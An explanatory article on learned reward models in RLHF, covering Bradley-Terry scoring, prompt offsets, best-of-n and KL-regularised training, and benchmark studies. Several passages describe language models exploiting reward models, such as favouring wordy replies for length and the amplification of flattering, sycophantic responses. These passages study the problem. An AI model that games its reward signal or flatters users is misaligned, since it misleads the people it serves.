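# Whether learned reward models keep stable rankings across contexts and annotator pools

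## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for its ranking to be stable?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers of AI chatbots train reward models to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use the scores to train the language model that writes the responses to produce ones people like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because many of the things people want from a chatbot are hard to write down as rules. For example, most people can choose between two short poems, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

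When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers now often reward correct results directly instead of using a model of human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process, used mostly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reward models are still used for that work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, uses scores from an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collects no new human comparisons. The language model writes new responses during training, and the scores determine which ones to reinforce. No annotator sees these responses, so the training depends on whether the reward model's ranking still holds outside the context where it was learned.

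### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators often also indicate how strong their preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no option for a tie. The Anthropic researchers, like others, reduced each answer to A or B before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Both responses may also be wrong, in which case the annotator has only picked the less bad one.

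The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also suits the ranking of sports teams. It gives every response a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

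P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score gap. If the gap is 0, the chance that annotators prefer A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, A is e ≈ 2.72 times as strong, and annotators should prefer it 2.72/3.72 of the time, or 73%. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88%. Because the chance depends only on the gap, comparisons can't determine the prompt offset, a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt.

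Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response is 1 point behind. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when A scores almost exactly 1 point higher, because the model then predicts a 73–27 split.

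That 73–27 split could arise in two ways. All 100 annotators may have found the choice close and leaned slightly toward A, or 73 may have firmly wanted A and 27 firmly wanted B. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions that would justify the formula: each response has one fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that when people want different things, fitting one score amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose on purpose. Under ideal conditions, this method orders responses by Borda score, the chance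 that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative.

Reward modelling also has much less data than the analogy with sports suggests. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard that had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with one other response, once. That makes N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N at the very least. Developers therefore train one model on all the comparisons together instead of estimating each score separately. They take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. A response gets its score from its resemblance, in that representation, to other responses that won or lost. Every score therefore depends on generalisation, including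 the scores of responses the annotators saw.

### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. The result depends only on the order of the scores, and specifically on which response comes first.

The other use is KL-regularised training, which does change the language model. Its objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in its standard form, is to choose the new model so as to maximise

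average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses the new model writes, of the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

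The problem has an exact solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, which means that r(y) − β log(new probability / starting probability) must come out the same for every response y. Rearranging gives

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Halpern and colleagues use the letter β for the reciprocal, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker penalty.

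Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the share of B rises to 40%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 93%. Best-of-16 would return B whenever at least one of the sixteen samples is B, which happens 97% of the time. The reward model ranks B over A in every case, and if that ranking is wrong, the damage depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. In practice, reinforcement learning only approximates the formula, since nobody can enumerate all possible responses.

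### Stable with respect to what?

A reward model's within-prompt ranking, the order it gives the responses to one prompt, should consistently match the preferences it is meant to predict. The order itself should sometimes change. A terse legal definition of armed robbery may be the best answer for a law student and the worst for a class of teenagers, and a good reward model should reverse its order when the prompt mentions the teenagers. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three directions in which the match between ranking and preferences has to extend beyond the training data, and each raises a separate question.

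A reward model's ranking can be stable across new prompts, new responses and different annotator pools. A reward model trained on comparisons from casual chat may have to rank answers to questions about tax or medication. New responses are hard to avoid even when the prompts stay the same, because training against the reward model's scores changes what the language model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes recalibrating an automated preference judge against human labels at intervals, to keep the two from drifting apart as the language model changed. A different annotator pool may contain people other than those who made the comparisons, or the same groups in different proportions.

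For new prompts and responses, the natural standard for judging a reward model's ranking is what the original annotators would have chosen. There is no such natural standard for a new pool of annotators. A ranking can conflict with the new pool's preferences because it accurately reflects those of the original pool.

Researchers use three measures, which can give different results. Pair accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Rank correlation compares two whole orders; Spearman's version runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Selection quality is how good the top-scoring response actually is. Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C, D, and one reward model orders them B, A, C, D while another orders them A, B, D, C. Both models get five of the six pairs right and have a Spearman correlation of 0.8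 with the human order. But best-of-4 selection returns B, the second-best response, with the first model and A, the best, with the second.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) had language models write four responses in contrasting styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then rewrite each prompt four ways so that each version suited exactly one response. A reward model that always ranked the responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the right response out of four 25% of the time. Of the 24 models tested on pairs, the best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the one in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, with 69.97%. No model picked the right response out of four more than 49.27% of the time. *RMGAP* also measures consistency, the share of cases in which three paraphrases of a prompt produce the same order of all four responses. The correct answers come from how language models built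 the test, with people inspecting a 20% sample, so these figures reflect sensitivity to instructions more than agreement with any particular group of people.

The evidence is mixed on how well pair accuracy predicts a reward model's ability to select good responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares three ways of training a stronger reward model on a weaker model's labels, including cases where the training and test preference data came from different sources. The method with the best pair accuracy also chose the best of four responses most often, beating the simplest method by 2.22 percentage points on average. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks several reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the results they deliver in use, and finds a Spearman correlation between the two rankings of only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The two rival benchmarks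 it tests do worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Measuring the selected response directly seems safer, though it takes more resources and needs a judge other than the reward model under test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a typical design in which 20 reward models each pick from 16 responses per prompt, a separate evaluation grades the picks, and the researchers check whether the resulting ranking of reward models matches the benchmark's.

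### Why a ranking fails to carry over

A low score on any of these measures does not show what caused it, and different causes need different remedies. Suppose that the preferred answer in every training comparison was both longer and more accurate. For a new prompt, the model must then rank a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one.

One possibility is that the data never determined the ranking. Scoring by length and scoring by accuracy fit the comparisons equally well, and which one a training run ends up with is partly luck. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless, like the prompt offset, but others are not, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023)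 showed in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds for pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and for fine-tuning on the task. On held-out comparisons of text summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. The different choices could have been equally good, but models from other pretraining seeds also gave the chosen responses markedly lower scores than the model that had chosen them. These models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, although the gap did not close as size increased within that range.

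Another possibility is that the annotators wanted something different from the new users, such as longer answers. In that case, the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences correctly, and retraining it with another seed would give the same ranking. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early projects, between annotators or between annotators and researchers, and argues that a single score lets the majority prevail wherever preferences differ. The rates alone don't show how much of the disagreement was about values, since careless clicks and near-ties also lower agreement.

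Lastly, the network may have learned the wrong feature. For example, annotators might care about accuracy and label every pair correctly, but repeated training runs end up rewarding length because it is easier to detect. This overlaps with the undetermined case, because a model usually learns a misleading feature when there is a gap in the data. But here the error is systematic, so comparing several training runs won't reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged reward models with different seeds, hoping their errors would cancel. This helped, but in one example every model gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Developers often treat length as a known problem, and the *Rufus-Air* recipe subtracts a penalty proportional to it.

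New comparisons between short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones, made by the same annotators, would help if the original data did not determine the ranking or if the network had learned to favor length. They would not help users whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

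## Can scores given to answers to different prompts be compared?

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons contain no direct evidence about how scores for one prompt should relate to scores for another. Developers still compare scores across prompts, for example when they filter a dataset that covers thousands of prompts and keep only the highest-scoring responses.

### Why comparisons leave the offset open

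Take any reward model r and add a prompt offset c(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For any two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Since Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on this gap, r and r′ predict the same probability for every comparison and have the same loss. They also rank the answers to each prompt identically, because the gap keeps its sign. The argument doesn't limit c(x), which could be 0 for poems and a million for tax questions.

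Conversely, if two reward models predict the same chance for every pair of responses to a prompt, their scores for that prompt can differ only by an offset. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal chances require equal gaps, which means r′ − r is the same for every response.

Suppose a developer has two responses to prompt A, which score 2.0 and 1.0, and two responses to prompt B, which score 0.5 and −0.5. The developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses, which are both to A. Adding 3 to both B scores makes them 3.5 and 2.5, so the developer keeps both responses to B instead. Adding 1 would lead the developer to keep the better response to each prompt. Neither change affects the 1-point gap within each prompt, so the predicted preferences stay the same and all three sets of scores fit the within-prompt comparisons equally well.

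### Which uses the offset affects

Best-of-n and pair accuracy only compare responses to the same prompt, so a per-prompt offset c(x) has no effect on them. The offset also doesn't change which language model is best under KL-regularised training, because it adds c(x) to the average score for a prompt whatever the language model writes. In the formula for the optimum, every e^(r(y)/β) is multiplied by e^(c(x)/β), and so is Z, so the factor cancels.

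| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, pair accuracy | None |
| KL-regularised training | None on the optimum |
| Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of a dataset | Can change which responses stay |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Can change which responses pass |
| Routing prompts between language models | Depends on the rule |

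Routing means sending each prompt to one of several language models, usually to save money on easy prompts. Some routers pick the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a charge for its cost. They compare models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels. Other routers use a cheap model unless its predicted score falls below a fixed number, such as 1.0, so the offset can change which model they use.

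Offsets can also matter within a single prompt when a developer combines several reward models, because each model has its own offset. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 3. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each response gets 0 and 1 and picks the second response. Adding 5 to all of the second model's scores makes the lower scores 2 and 1, so the first response wins. Averaging the two models' scores would pick the second response in both cases.

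### Do the offsets carry any information?

A trained reward model's offset could be arbitrary, or it could reflect real differences in quality between responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by pooling responses to many prompts, keeping the highest-scoring 30% and measuring their quality.

Their main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, and each reward model selects 454 of the 1,512 responses. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. Six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected responses that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, which is about half of the possible gain.

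Most of the gain the reward models missed was in comparing responses to different prompts. If each model had kept its within-prompt rankings but chosen the ideal number of responses from each prompt, its average would have been 0.36 to 0.48 points higher. Also correcting the within-prompt rankings would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. The ideal numbers depend on the same noisy ratings used to grade the result, so no reward model could realistically capture all of that gain.

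**Subtracting an estimated offset.** Two small language models wrote twelve extra responses to each prompt. The researchers used the average score of these responses as the prompt's estimated offset and subtracted it from the scores of the four original responses, which does not change their ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and selection got worse at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. If the offsets were pure noise, subtracting them should have improved the selection.

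The loss was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model in the *Rufus-Air* recipe. Subtraction replaced half of its selected responses. The replaced responses had an average rating of 3.31 and the new ones 2.65, so the average for the full selection fell by 0.33 points.

Subtraction also lowered the pass rate on IFEval, a test of whether responses follow checkable instructions, by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. The effect was weaker on news summaries, with a clear loss for four models and a tiny, statistically unclear gain for one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers asked for ratings, also selected less helpful HelpSteer responses after subtraction.

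The subtracted score measures how much better a response is than what a small language model would have written for that prompt, which is reasonable to measure but isn't what the annotators rated. Some HelpSteer prompts have consistently good responses, and with subtraction, fewer responses to those prompts were selected. Depending on the reward model, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

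So the raw offsets contain information, though they seem to exaggerate the differences between prompts. One measure of this is the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts, which is about 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if every response to a prompt gets the same score. On HelpSteer the share was 0.26 for human ratings and 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen released reward models and judges. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different raters and responses, it was roughly 0 for people and 0.34 to 0.64 for the six main reward models.

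Rating noise explains part of the gap on HelpSteer, because careless ratings make responses to the same prompt look less alike than they are. Correcting for this noise raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed rater reliability. On HelpSteer2, the human share stays near 0 after the correction. However, the between-prompt share is a poor guide for choosing a reward model, and the model with the lowest share did not select the best responses.

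**Training the offset directly.** The researchers also trained reward models on the ratings themselves. For each prompt, the ordinary squared-error loss splits into two parts:

loss = average of (each response's error − average error)² + (average score − average rating)²

Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model scores them 3 and 1. Both errors are −1, so the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Only the second part penalises a constant offset from the ratings.

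The researchers trained three versions on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One used the correct average rating for each prompt, one used averages shuffled between prompts, and one left out the second part of the loss. They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, used the same five random seeds for each version, and tested all of them on the same 1,123 new prompts. On those prompts, random selection would give 2.85 and sorting by the ratings would give 3.81.

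| Prompt averages in training | Kept responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Kept responses, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Left out | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct averages improved the selected responses by 0.118 points over leaving the averages out (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), which increased the gain over random selection by almost a third. The difference was positive for every seed at both sizes. The model without averages had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer choosing by pair accuracy would have picked the wrong model for filtering. The shuffled version also had a target for each prompt's average score but did worse than the correct version, which suggests that the benefit comes from the information in the averages.

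A second round of training used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. On the original pool of 378 prompts, the Bradley-Terry model's selection averaged 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the version with correct averages and 2.83 for random selection. Bradley-Terry training therefore produced about half as much gain over random selection as the version with correct averages. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a rating contains more information than a choice.

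These models were trained separately, so they differ in more than their offsets. The versions with correct and shuffled averages ordered 16% of within-prompt pairs differently, which is within the 15% to 19% disagreement between retrained copies of one configuration. In best-of-4 selection, the correct averages had an advantage of only 0.021 points, and the interval included zero. When the models selected across prompts, the advantage was 0.078.

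For each of the six released reward models, the researchers found the score threshold that keeps 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer. In the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

The quality of the kept responses changed less. They averaged 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2, about the same as on the original half, though the two datasets used different raters. In some cases, the kept responses included more bad ones. For one model, the share rated below 2 rose from 0.4% to 8%.

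It is unclear how much this matters for the final language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by scores with the reference average subtracted. The two filters kept quite different data, but both copies beat the starting model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons. The judges often changed their verdict when the order of the two responses changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The main result also rests on 378 prompts with a single rater per response, and the training experiments used small models.

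### Removing, fixing or predicting the offset

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the offset does harm even in training within one prompt. A reward model reads the prompt and the response together, so it may not learn an offset that depends only on the prompt. If every training response to "write an academic paper" looks like an academic paper, the reward model may give the extra score to the format. During reinforcement learning, the language model may then write an academic paper when the user asked for a short brief, because that format scores higher.

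They give an example in which a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an actual advertisement at −3.15, so it ranked the article higher. A bonus that depends on the response is not strictly a prompt offset, so the proof above doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same.

Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of responses to it. An extra term in the loss pulls the scores toward this prediction, and the developer subtracts the prediction before reinforcement learning. With this method the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction takes the same number from every response to a prompt, so it can't have caused that reversal. The extra term must have caused it by changing what the reward model learns. Subtraction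 can still make reinforcement learning less noisy, which Wang and colleagues count among its benefits. This doesn't conflict with the *Poolwise* results, since the offset helps with filtering but not with training against the scores.

Another approach is to train on labels that mean the same thing for every prompt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses real chatbot conversations and treats the user's next message as a sign of how satisfied they were with the last response. A language model sorted these messages into levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a first sample, about 82% of the messages expressed no clear opinion and only 1% were positive, so the researchers had to look for indirect signs of approval, such as an engaged follow-up question. The final dataset has 186,000 responses labelled from 1 to 4.

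The reward model learns the probability that a response's label exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2 and that it exceeds 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Adding an offset to the scores would change the predicted satisfaction for each response and increase the loss, so the training data determine the level of the scores.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out responses to different prompts, each labelled as satisfying or not. They measured how often a satisfying response scored higher than an unsatisfying one, and their model clearly beat several reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. But the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, which gives their model an advantage. Labels also depend on who is asking, so if people who ask for code complain more than people who ask for poems,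 code will get lower scores even when it is just as good.

In the *Poolwise* test, which uses ratings from a different source, the responses WildReward selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24. The averages for the six main reward models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, so WildReward had no visible advantage. Perhaps paid annotators' ratings measure something different from satisfaction in real conversations.

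Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, asked whether the offsets are at least predictable. They had five language models each write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts covering coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Three reward models scored the responses, and the researchers averaged each reward model's scores over the 32 responses. They then fitted a simple linear model to predict these averages from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. On new prompts, the linear model explained 22% to 59% of the variation in the averages, depending on the language model and the reward model.

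That is surprising if one takes the Bradley-Terry model literally, because the average score includes the offset. The researchers speculate that reward models see many prompts with few responses each, which may push them toward one common scale, and that refusals get low scores everywhere. Some of the predictability comes from differences between categories. Within mathematics or instruction following, the linear model sometimes explained almost nothing.

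Offsets can be predictable without being meaningful. For example, a reward model that added 3 points to every answer to a coding prompt for no reason would have very predictable offsets. The routing results don't show that the offsets are meaningful either. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a charge for cost, and this did better than using any single model. This rule compares scores for the same prompt, so the offset cancels and the router would work just as well with arbitrary offsets. The reward models also graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the routed answers.

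### When agreement across prompts hides bad choices

Agreement across prompts can also be high while the within-prompt rankings are poor. Suppose people rate two responses to an easy prompt 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt 0.2 and 0.1. A judge gives them 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation between the judge and the people is 0.96, but the judge has picked the worse response for both prompts.

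Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores released with the data. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. When GPT-5 chose the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

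Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and the overall correlation mainly reflects these differences. Adding a deliberately bad response to every prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar responses apart. Four of the five other judges that Landesberg tested recovered less than half of the possible improvement, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and the four responses mostly came from different language models or instructions, so the percentages may not carry over to best-of-n with a single model.

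Part of the problem was rounding. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of the pairs were ties. When Landesberg asked it to choose the better of two responses shown side by side, it captured 61% of the possible improvement on 7,000 pairs, compared with 21% when it scored them separately. In a stricter test with four responses and a limit on how much text the judge could process, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response once.

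## What changes when the scores are transformed but their order is kept?

Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, but other monotone transformations can change them. Squaring the scores 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9. The order is the same, but the gap between the second and third responses grows from 1 to 5.

Sun and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter. A reward model only has to help find good responses, they say, so its scores can be any monotone transformation of the true ones, a property they call order consistency. The transformation would distort the predicted preference probabilities, but they expect optimisation to give the same results. They apply this claim to sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-n, and to contextual bandits, where a program picks one option at a time to suit the situation. The claim is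 false for several other uses of reward models.

### Uses that depend only on the order

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derived the chance that best-of-n returns a particular response. Let p be the probability that the starting model writes the response, and F the probability that it writes something with a lower score. If there are no ties, their formula simplifies to

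chance of returning the response = (F + p)^n − F^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n samples scores higher, and the second removes the cases where the response isn't among the samples. In the earlier best-of-16 example, response B has F = 0.8 and p = 0.2, which gives the same 97%. The scores affect this probability only through F, which depends on their order.

Pair accuracy and Spearman correlation also depend only on the order. Keeping the top-scoring 30% of a dataset gives the same selection if the same transformation applies to every prompt, but a different transformation for each prompt could change the selection, just as prompt offsets can. A developer who uses a fixed cut-off would have to transform it too to keep the same selection.

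### Averages

Suppose one language model always writes responses that score 2, while another writes responses that score 0 half the time and 3 half the time. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the first model looks better. Replacing every score r with e^r keeps the scores in the same order but changes the averages to 7.39 and (1 + 20.09)/2 = 10.54, so the second model looks better. The averages depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which the order doesn't determine.

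The same problem arises when a language model improves on some prompts and gets worse on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better responses to the other two, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on which response won can always find the most preferred model among those the developer could train.

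The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two responses' scores from how often annotators choose each one. But nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one. Both pairs would have similar gaps, even though dangerous advice is much worse than a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 held-out comparisons during an ordinary preference-training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start, so training was already improving results on some prompts at the expense of others.

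One proposal is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took 6% to 10% longer per pair than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain learnable information, but it is weaker evidence that they measure value correctly, because the test used the same kind of answer that the first model was trained on. The payments were also hypothetical.

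### KL-regularised training

KL-regularised training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the gaps between scores affect the result. In the earlier example, A and B started at 80% and 20%, and a gap of 1 point raised B's share to 40% with β = 1. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, squaring the scores before training changes them to 1 and 4 and raises B's share to 83%. Taking logarithms instead changes them to 0 and 0.69, and B's share is 33%.

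An affine change multiplies all scores by a positive number and adds a constant. The constant cancels, as the prompt offset does. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that repeated training is also equivalent to lowering β, since N rounds, each starting from the previous result, have the same optimum as one round with β/N.

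The gaps can even determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact formula, which in the notation used here is

change in how often a behaviour occurs = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* takes the covariance over the starting model's responses. In it, g is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the others. Suppose half of the starting model's responses are candid and always score 2, and the other half are flattering and score 0 or 3 equally often. The flattering responses score lower on average. With β = 4, their share falls from 50% to 49%. With β = 1, it rises to 59%, because exponentiating gives the responses that score 3 much more weight. The direction changes at a β of about 2.1.

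Uncertainty about a single response can have a similar effect. If a reward model gives a range of possible scores, a developer has to reduce them to one score for training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an optimistic score, β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β), where r is a possible score. This is never below the plain average. For example, a response with equal chances of scoring 0 or 3 has an average of 1.5, but with β = 1 its optimistic score is 2.36, so it would rank above a response with a certain score of 2.

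### Tasks with several steps

In some tasks, each step has a score, and the path with the highest total is best. Suppose one path has scores of 2 and 2, and another has 3 and 0. The totals are 4 and 3, so the first path is better. Squaring the step scores gives 4 + 4 = 8 and 9 + 0 = 9, which makes the second path better.

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the step scores preserve the set of optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The new scores R₂ have the same optimal policies as the old ones if and only if some function Ψ gives every state a value such that

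average of (R₂ for the step + γ × Ψ(next state)) ≤ Ψ(current state)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The number γ, which is below 1, discounts later steps. The function Ψ is the value of each state under the new scores, so the condition requires the old best actions to reach that value and all others to fall short.

The squared scores fail this test. Without discounting, the starting state would have a value of 8 if the first path were still optimal, but the second path is worth 9, which violates the inequality.

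Other changes keep the same path best even though they change the order of the step scores. Suppose a developer adds 10 to the first step of the first path and subtracts 10 from its second step. The steps now score 12 and −8, but the total is still 4, so the first path still wins. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds a value for the state a step reaches and subtracts a value for the state it leaves. In tasks with several steps, preserving the order of the step scores is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to preserve the best choice.

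In a one-step task, the condition requires only that the best response to each prompt stay the best. If a language model could write the best response to every prompt and there were no penalty, the order of the other responses wouldn't matter.

Skalse and colleagues also compare what unlimited data of different kinds reveals about the scores. Error-free comparisons between sequences of steps never determine the scale of the step scores, and in some environments they are consistent with any monotone transformation of those scores that keeps zero at zero. Choices between gambles over complete sequences determine the total scores up to an affine change. Comparisons with errors can be more informative than error-free ones. If annotators make more mistakes when two sequences are close in value, the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. This works only if the errors follow the assumed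 formula, an assumption that Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

If the gaps between scores matter and Bradley-Terry scores may have the wrong gaps, a developer could choose a better transformation before training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a transformation from a definition of what training should achieve.

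They start from the idea that a response is either good or not. An ideal language model would write what the starting model writes, restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's starting probability by the chance that it is good and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. To let developers control the strength of the effect, Wang and colleagues raise that chance to the power 1/β:

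new probability ∝ starting probability × P(good)^(1/β)

KL-regularised training on a score u multiplies the starting probability by e^(u/β). The two expressions match if u = log P(good).

The remaining step is to get P(good) from a Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of that as σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of the reference. The transformed score is therefore

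u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The subtraction is necessary because of the prompt offset. Suppose two responses score 0 and 1. Without a reference, their transformed scores are −0.69 and −0.31, and with β = 1, training raises the odds of the higher-scoring response by a factor of 1.46. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, but the transformed scores become −0.007 and −0.002, and the factor drops to 1.004. Subtracting a reference score first cancels the added 5.

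The transformation is nearly a straight line far below the reference and nearly flat far above it. Raising a score from 3 points below the reference to 2 points below adds 0.92 to the transformed score, while raising it from 2 points above to 3 points above adds 0.08. Training therefore focuses more on improving poor responses than on raising the scores of good ones.

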